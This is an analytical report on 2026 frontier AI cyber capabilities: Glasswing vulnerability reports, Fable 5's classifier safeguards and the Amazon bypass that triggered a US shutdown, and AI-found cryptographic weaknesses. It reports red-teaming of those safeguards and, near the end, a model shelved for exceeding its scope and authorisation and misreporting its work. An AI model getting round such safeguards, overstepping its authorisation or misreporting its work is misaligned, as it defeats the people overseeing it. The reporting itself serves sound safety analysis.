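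The report also described about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. But other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better. He concluded that the excitement about it was mainly marketing. His experience is good evidence that the model finds little in code that other tools have already searched thoroughly. It is weaker evidence about ordinary software, since few projects get as much scrutiny as curl.

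On 8 October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request and leaves the maintainers to judge the results. By then, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws and said it didn't have enough people to check the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports on the dashboard had gone to maintainers without an outside firm checking them.

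curl signed up and received 45 reports of vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, accepts five of them, all of low severity. He classes 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not even that. The last report was wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

By Stenberg's count, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. This helps explain why some maintainers find the reports disappointing even though Anthropic says outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. The firms judge whether a flaw is real, while maintainers also have to decide whether anyone could use it in an attack and whether to fix it before doing other work. curl had recently tightened its criteria for calling something a vulnerability, which lowered the share of vulnerabilities somewhat.

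Maintainers also tend to rate flaws as less severe than the model does. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings for flaws that both had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic had reported a similar gap in May. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, confirmed that severity for only 62.4% of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical.

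Maintainers need time to handle even accurate reports. Stenberg complains that the AI reports are far too long and that most of the suggested patches needed further work. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and the company set up a partnership to help maintainers sort through reports. But it also plans to cut the period before it publishes serious flaws from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline gives users earlier warning, but volunteers who are already behind may not have a patch ready by then.

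Mozilla had a better experience partly because its engineers could decide where to search, discard reports that a test didn't confirm, and assign people to the fixes. A volunteer project that receives 45 reports in one morning has none of these advantages.

### Whether the restriction held

Anthropic restricted the model to chosen partners, but in April 2026 unauthorised users gained access through a vendor's environment. The restriction therefore depended on other companies' security as well as Anthropic's own. A theft of the model's parameters would have been more serious, because Anthropic can cut off a user's access but cannot recall a stolen copy.

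On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It had good reason to do so, as it estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), but each also created another place from which access could leak.

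Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need the most advanced tools, too many to select one by one. It planned to offer Mythos-level abilities for specific defensive tasks through its existing Cyber Verification Program, which lifted some safeguards for approved security professionals. In October, it replaced Glasswing's access arrangements with three tiers of verified access. This brought its approach closer to OpenAI's, which also gives vetted users different levels of freedom.

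### Whether the fixes prevented attacks

The results support Anthropic's April claims about how many flaws its model could find. They provide little evidence of how well the model exploits flaws, because neither Mozilla nor Mosk counted working exploits. They also don't test Anthropic's warning of severe consequences, which was about attackers having such a model. They do change the assessment of where the danger lies. By May, Anthropic had concluded that finding flaws was no longer the hard part, and that the riskiest period would be when models find flaws quickly but people are still slow to fix them.

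So far, attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws that Anthropic and its partners disclosed. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. Before the launch, according to Mosk, attackers exploited 1.4% of Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese firms, with a standard error of 0.4 points.

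The lower share of exploited flaws does not mean that attacks became rarer. Companies often learn of a flaw because someone is already using it, while a model that scans code mostly finds flaws nobody is using. Adding thousands of unused flaws to the total lowers the share even if attackers behave as before. The number of exploited flaws did not change measurably compared with the large non-Chinese firms. The estimate for the first three months after publication is compatible with anything from a 68% fall to a 38% rise.

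A count of fixed flaws doesn't show what attackers would have found by themselves. Mosk's main estimate implies about 2,800 additional disclosures in six months. Attackers eventually exploited 2.4% of the flaws that these firms had disclosed before the launch. The fixes stopped attackers from exploiting about 67 flaws if they would have exploited the additional ones at the same rate, but none if they would never have found them. Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is some evidence that other people find the same flaws.

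A patch also protects only the users who install it. Mosk could see when a vendor released a fix but not when customers installed it. Until they do, publication may help attackers more than it helps customers.

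## Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6: when the US government stepped in

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a slightly stronger model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, which was sold to the public, had safeguards that blocked hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later, Anthropic switched off both versions in response to an order from the US government.

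### One model in two versions

Anthropic had made better safeguards its condition for such a release. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, says the main reason for the timing was greater confidence in those safeguards.

Fable 5's hacking safeguard works in two stages. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags suspicious ones. A separate AI model, called a classifier, then examines the flagged conversations and helps decide whether to block them. When the system blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Anthropic tells the user. An ordinary customer should therefore get no more help with hacking from Fable 5 than from a model that was already on sale.

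The classifiers also block a good deal of dual-use work, such as looking for flaws in one's own software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the safeguards for all subjects combined intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

Both versions cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, which had been expensive to run, so lower costs may have helped make a public launch possible, along with better safeguards.

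### What the system card reported

In the joint system card for the two versions, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the strongest model at hacking that it had evaluated. But it was only a little better than Mythos Preview on most tests. The table gives results with the safeguards off.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average steps reached out of 16 | 10.75 | 9.90 | 5.56 |
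| CyberGym, known flaws reproduced | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| Open-source projects, crashes that let the model write to memory | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

The Firefox test shows the largest gain over Mythos Preview but is also the hardest to interpret. Anthropic used the same 50 crash categories as in April, when almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, so Mythos 5 may just be more reliable at exploiting a few easy targets.

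AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 and found it about as capable as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, the same as the newer version of Mythos Preview, but failed to complete Cooling Tower. AISI also used a new range, Doing Life, which adds antivirus software and other basic protections to a network like the one in The Last Ones. No model finished Doing Life. Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model, although Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average.

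Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1, the lower of the two cyber tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known methods of attack but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and develop new methods. Anthropic wrote that it chose to add the blocks because of the model's test scores. A Tier 1 rating therefore did not necessarily mean that Anthropic considered a model safe to release without special protection.

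With little difference in ability between Mythos 5 and the model that Anthropic had withheld, the case for releasing Fable 5 depended almost entirely on the safeguards. They stopped 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, after an average of 27 turns, but that test includes no effort to get round them. Anthropic therefore also had people and software attack the safeguards:

- In a public competition, participants made about 100,000 attempts and succeeded on only two tasks, both fairly simple. They were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar protection, and they could not automate their attacks.
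- An AI system built to find weaknesses got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.
- AISI obtained answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a complete one.

Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. It expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to repair them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak. The several-day estimate is a fairly modest claim for a product anyone could buy, since a criminal group or an intelligence agency can spend longer on a valuable target. Anthropic relied on its monitoring to catch such attackers while they were still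 trying.

### From the order to the return

Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Export controls restrict which foreigners may receive sensitive goods or technology. The directive barred all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

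Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it suspended both models worldwide but kept its other models available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the government's action the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual right to compensation.

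The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic complained that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

During the two weeks of negotiations that followed, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

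Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms for lifting the controls in a letter to Anthropic. The company committed to actively look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations for the time being.

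In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it will give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It says it will also tell officials about significant jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

The new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted more harmless programming work. Within days, users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

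### How serious was the bypass?

The government never published its technical case for the controls. An unnamed senior White House official told Politico that they were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Officials also feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse such models. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

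Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, described the flaws as simple and already known. It argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over such a narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would stop. In a later account, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws.

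Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models, and several found the same flaws, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic also reported that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

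More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's technical argument in an open letter. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told the Wall Street Journal that this kind of information helps defenders far more than attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*.

The comparison with other models is good evidence that Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't already get, though it is weaker evidence about what else they might have got from Fable 5. Anthropic deliberately blocks many harmless requests so that someone who gets just past the edge of the safeguards reaches nothing dangerous, and it believed Amazon had gone no further than this. But AISI had already obtained answers about exploitation and made progress on longer attacks. A cautious official could find AISI's results, which Anthropic had published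 at launch, more worrying than Amazon's.

Some observers doubted that the bypass was the real reason for the order. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had tried to limit the military's use of its models, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. One commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were not seriously alarmed by Fable 5 and wanted to punish Anthropic. Rozenshtein, a law professor writing in Lawfare, attributed the crisis to personality conflicts as well as disputed technical facts.

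This suspicion is hard to dismiss because the government published no reasons and took no such action against the other models that could reproduce Amazon's results. But it lifted the controls in less than three weeks, and by then it had also asked OpenAI, with which it had no comparable quarrel, to hold back a model. Officials could have been worried about hacking and also more willing to compel a company they disliked.

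The order's legal basis was doubtful whatever the motive. Export controls on technology usually apply to a defined item or a prohibited use, such as weapons development, while this order cut off an online service for a whole class of people. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export law a strained fit. The Commerce Department might have relied on a formal category for AI model parameters, but it had withdrawn the rule creating that category in May 2025. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no court ruled on whether the department had the power it claimed.

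### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to give the public immediate access to its GPT-5.6 models. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

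OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and gave the government their names. The Information reported that chief executive Sam Altman had told staff this was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible. In public he called the limited launch "bad news", and the company objected to making such a process the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

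At officials' request, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a preview that outwardly resembled Project Glasswing. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview on its own judgement, whereas OpenAI considered GPT-5.6 ready for general release, and its own framework allowed a public launch. The government had set a stricter condition without explaining what would satisfy it.

The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, after a wait of just under two weeks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared the launch. A White House official disputed that wording, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

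### A voluntary framework or a licence?

The official was referring to an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, before either intervention. It told government agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give them early access to the most capable models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes that the order imposes no licensing or approval requirement. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises one.

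Government access can last up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Mondaq. This period comes before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners or releases it publicly. Under such an arrangement, officials could have examined Mythos Preview before the Glasswing companies received it. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where companies and the government can share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs.

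The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Adam Conner (2026) called the result a licensing system in practice. Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, which had published his argument in August as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

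Conner concedes that no single measure amounts to licensing, but argues that together they do. The government had shown with Fable 5 that it could take a leading product off the market within hours. When it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the company knew what might happen if it refused, so Conner considers its agreement voluntary in name only. In his account, the administration thus influenced which standards a model had to meet, who received it first and when everyone else could have it. He thinks the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to set the rules and courts to review the decisions. Under a secret system, he warns, a president could give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other.

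The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) agreed, from a different part of the political spectrum. Published on the day of OpenAI's preview, it recalled its writer's earlier prediction that the order would produce involuntary preapproval and cited Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

Calling this a licensing system is open to dispute, because such a system requires permission by default and no American law required OpenAI or Anthropic to get permission before releasing a model in the United States. Just Security argues that the president could not create that requirement without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. A company that disagreed with a request could therefore refuse and sue. The government had also publicly intervened in only two launches, both while it was still designing the framework, and both restrictions ended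 within three weeks. It could have been improvising during an unusual month rather than establishing a lasting system.

For June and July, Conner's account fits the facts better. A right to refuse protects a company less if it can lose its main product for weeks before a judge rules. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick himself wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies needed no approval. It is much less certain whether the arrangement has since become a settled licensing system, because outsiders can't read the framework or see what officials ask for in private.

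One of Conner's open questions is whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That would matter a great deal for disclosure because many of the best independent results on hacking come from Britain's AISI. The framework evidently did not stop OpenAI from giving AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts the case for security reviews but proposes publishing the thresholds that trigger them. Export rules for encryption long worked this way. The government published the key length at which the rules applied but kept its assessment methods secret. Hacking ability has no equally simple measure, but even with a rough public threshold, developers would know in advance whether to expect a review.

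### The price of candour

Before June 2026, a developer that warned about its own model mainly risked criticism and lost sales. Such a warning could now also help officials justify taking the model off the market. Conner traces the executive order to the April announcement of Mythos Preview. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the abilities Anthropic described then were reportedly the kind that led to the June directive.

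Anthropic had also told the public that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, differing only in their safeguards, and that someone would probably break those safeguards one day. It had spent two months explaining how dangerous the model would be in the wrong hands without them. Anyone who believed all this had reason to be alarmed by a bypass three days after launch, even though Anthropic could argue that this bypass was harmless.

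Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One invites experts to attack its safeguards and publishes their partial successes, while the other commissions a few easy tests and reports that its safeguards held. If officials act on these reports, they are more likely to restrict the first model, even though it may be safer. Both companies would then learn to test less thoroughly or publish less.

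A short government restriction can be excellent publicity because it suggests that the product is almost too powerful to sell, as *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* observed about GPT-5.6. A developer may therefore still want to boast about what its model can do. Admitting to weak safeguards has no such advertising value, and after Fable 5 it is riskier than disclosing capabilities.

Outside researchers may also hesitate to share their findings if doing so could lead to a shutdown. Amazon's report contributed to a worldwide shutdown that also affected customers of its own cloud service. To make reporting easier, Anthropic opened a programme for people who discover jailbreaks in Fable 5. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing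 tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on added ability. With an agreed scale, officials might have asked for repairs instead of imposing a ban. The scale would do less to settle disputes if developers scored the jailbreaks in their own products.

Developers have less to gain from understating a model's hacking capabilities when the government tests it independently, so Anthropic's commitments after the shutdown should help. The commitments may do less for the public, since a company can satisfy the government in private and publish only a reassuring summary.

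There is little sign so far that developers have stopped disclosing dangerous capabilities. OpenAI announced in August that Astra might be Critical, even though it had seen what happened to Fable 5. Anthropic also kept publishing unfavourable findings. Its next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, were again one model with and without added classifiers, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. In their system card, Anthropic reported the strongest hacking results of any model it had released. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

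By November 2026 Fable and Mythos had reached version 5.2, and Fable was still the version for the general public. These later disclosures are encouraging, but they mostly cover what the models can do and how they behave. If the June shutdown made developers less willing to look for holes in their safeguards, the tests they skipped would not appear in any system card.

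## Cryptographic weaknesses found with AI, and what was kept back

In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on a cryptographic algorithm, with a full paper and working code. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the affected algorithms.

### Why mathematical weaknesses are harder to repair

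Cryptography keeps data secret and proves who sent it. Most systems rely on the same few algorithms. Each uses a mathematical problem that, as far as anyone knows, takes impossibly long to solve without a secret number called a key.

Mythos Preview had already found flaws in programs that carry out these algorithms, as it had in many other kinds of software. Such a flaw affects one program, and its maintainers can patch it, but a weakness in the algorithm itself affects every program that uses it, even if the programmers made no mistakes. One such weakness can therefore expose browsers, banks and phones from many suppliers at once.

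Replacing an algorithm also takes much longer than installing a patch, because both ends of every connection have to support the new algorithm. Some devices check their own software with an algorithm built into their hardware, so their owners may have to buy new devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

Governments had already planned one such replacement. A powerful enough quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could break the methods strangers commonly use to set up a secure connection. The new algorithms, called post-quantum cryptography, use different mathematical problems. Britain's NCSC wants large organisations to have a plan for the switch by 2028 and to finish it by 2035. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that a US executive order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

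Even fully replacing the encryption can't protect data that somebody has already copied. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes how intelligence agencies collect encrypted data they can't yet read, hoping to decrypt it later. If medical records must stay private for 20 years and an attack becomes practical in five, the records are already at risk.

### The attack on HAWK

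HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or software update comes unaltered from its supposed sender. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). They had entered it in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptography standards, and it had reached the third round after two years of expert review.

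Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with Mythos Preview, that halves HAWK's effective key strength. Key strength is the exponent when the number of steps an attack needs is written as a power of two, so halving it reduces an attacker's work by far more than half. For example, a search of 2^128 steps would fall to 2^64.

An attacker with a million computers, each performing a billion steps a second, would need about ten million billion years for a search of 2^128 steps and about five hours for one of 2^64 steps.

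Anthropic gives exact figures for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme. The best attack was thought to need 2^64 steps, and the new one needs 2^38. A single computer running a billion steps a second would finish the new attack in under five minutes, compared with almost 600 years for the old one. Larger versions are still impractical to attack.

The security of HAWK depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To recover a key, an attacker has to work out how to rotate one grid so that it coincides with another. Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's grid of a kind that earlier researchers had proved would make this easier. Those researchers didn't know whether anyone could find one.

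The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's API prices. Several copies of the model read the research literature, ran calculations and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it.

One Anthropic researcher supervised the work. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The model therefore did almost all of the mathematics, although a person chose the target and kept the project going.

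Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would restore its strength but remove much of its advantage over competing schemes. Its designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

### Why full publication did little harm

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no real messages or devices. Anthropic had told the designers in June and given advance copies of its findings to the US government and industry partners. It announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list the day it published the paper.

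NIST runs such competitions so that researchers can find weaknesses before anyone depends on an algorithm. An earlier candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable on a laptop in an hour. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better because the world was still choosing its new algorithms.

Anthropic published a second result the same day, an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used algorithm for encrypting data with a shared key. The standard version scrambles data in ten rounds, and the weakened form uses seven. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks on seven rounds but still impractical, because it would require the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker.

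Mythos Preview took a week to find this attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because it comes with code that anyone can run to see whether it recovers a key. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green calls the two results very different in quality.

Publication may still have helped potential attackers. Anthropic explained how it organised the search and released the model's written reasoning for the AES attack, along with the prompts that got the model to continue after it had responded that the task was impossible. Someone with a similar model could use the same approach on an algorithm that people do rely on.

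Anthropic asked how researchers should react if a model found an attack with immediate real-world consequences, and called on academia, government and industry to help answer the question.

### What the developers told the government

On 2 December, the NSA (the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

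The discoveries were separate from papers on lattices that Anthropic had published two days earlier. Those papers describe a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, but the attack beats existing methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Christopher Peikert, one of the outside cryptographers who reviewed the papers, said Anthropic had found no better attack on the standards themselves.

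*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the companies said in private. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. These conversations had been going on since the summer.

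A cryptographic algorithm can have a real weakness that still doesn't let anyone read a message. Breaking P-256, a widely used algorithm based on elliptic curves, is supposed to take about 2^128 steps. If someone found an attack that needed 2^100, cryptographers would call the algorithm broken, but the million computers in the earlier example would still need 40 million years to carry it out. The danger is that a further improvement could make the attack practical before people replace the algorithm.

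### The request to pause

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, that the companies continue the research only in tightly defined teams working closely with the agency. VandeHei could not determine whether all the companies had paused.

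The NSA has not explained the request publicly. According to VandeHei, one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A thief would have to copy an enormous file and run it on expensive computers to use a stolen advanced model, but the central idea of a cryptographic attack may fit on a few pages. Keeping the work to a small team leaves fewer people and computers for a spy to target.

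*Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a 30 November report in The Information that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the company's researchers to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The quoted passage does not mention the NSA, so it isn't clear whether Chen was responding to the agency.

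### The statement of 5 December

In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies wrote that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

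They did not name the affected algorithms or the models, or say how many steps an attack would take. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Anthropic had asked in July what to do about a dangerous discovery, but outsiders can't tell whether it had already made one.

The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, so readers can't tell what the companies would have left out on their own.

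Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause. Khaleej Times took their statement as apparent confirmation that testing continued (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). But the companies also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping develop new attacks. These measures would be compatible with continuing the research in small teams, as the NSA reportedly wanted.

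The most informative part of the statement is that both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, several years sooner than they had expected. A rushed migration is expensive and disruptive, so the companies probably consider the danger serious, even if it isn't immediate. The statement would also work poorly as advertising, since it contains no model names or test scores.

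### How much to keep secret

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts secrecy about dangerous findings but opposes slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser is an MIT professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She welcomes cooperation between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers, and thinks defenders need time before details of an attack are made public. But she argues that people trust cryptography because generations of researchers have tried to break it, and that a few laboratories or one country cannot contain mathematical discoveries.

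Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products and so has an interest in public confidence in cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite her argument in their statement, have an interest in keeping control of their own research.

Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument that others could too, though the companies have not said whether they found the same ones. A pause might still delay attackers by some months if open-weight models trail the best closed ones by as much in cryptography as in AISI's hacking tests, but replacing the algorithms takes years. A pause would also leave the companies and the government knowing less about which algorithms to replace first.

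If the NSA's reported request for a "pause" allowed small teams to continue, it was closer to Goldwasser's position than a full pause would be. They may differ mainly over who takes part. Goldwasser wants the wider research community involved, while the fear of theft is a reason to keep most of it out.

Christopher Soghoian, who writes about privacy and security, argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the secrecy itself does damage. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised not to reveal them. He fears that without reliable information, organisations will replace their cryptography in a panic and break important systems.

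He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and had kept them secret to use them. There is no public evidence that it did. But the agency has a conflict of interest when it advises on disclosure, because part of its job is to read other countries' communications.

Skilled attackers may have been able to work out which algorithms were affected even though their names were withheld. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA issued guidance telling operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that many websites use. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred within hours, from the methods the NSA singled out, that 256-bit elliptic curves such as P-256 were probably broken or much weaker than expected. He thought RSA, another common algorithm, might work as a stopgap.

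Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both were affected. A hospital with a small IT department still needs to know which one to replace first, while an attacker has time to investigate both.

### What outsiders can check

The two disclosures differ most in what they let an outsider test.

| | HAWK, July 2026 | Weaknesses announced in December 2026 |
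|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Named, not in use | Not named, in use |
| Size of the weakness | 2^64 steps reduced to 2^38 for HAWK-256 | Not given |
| Method | Full paper | Withheld |
| Practical test | Working code | None |
| Outside confirmation | Designers withdrew the scheme | Officials vouched for the findings |

The designers' withdrawal is strong confirmation, because they understood HAWK better than almost anyone and had good reason to defend it. For the December findings, the public has to rely on officials. According to HeadTopics, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technical director, said the discovery was new and valid, but he gave no details of how anyone had checked it.

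Some of this could change even if the method is never published. NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms, and the order may show which ones it trusts least. Mowshowitz reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256. That fits Valsorda's inference, although the companies may have drawn the same conclusion from the same guidance.

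Anthropic and OpenAI could also have published hashes of their findings, as Anthropic did for software flaws in April, but the joint statement includes none. If the hashed text is short, people can guess it and check whether their guess produces the same hash. On 29 November, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's forthcoming lattice paper, and by the next morning someone had worked out the title this way. Guessing would be hopeless if the hash covered the full paper and some added random text.

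## Models held back in autumn 2026

In the months before their joint statement on cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic held back several models they had already trained. The public learned of this from a cancelled launch, a news report based on unnamed sources and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These disclosures contained almost no test results and named no software flaws.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

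According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) that the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to users.

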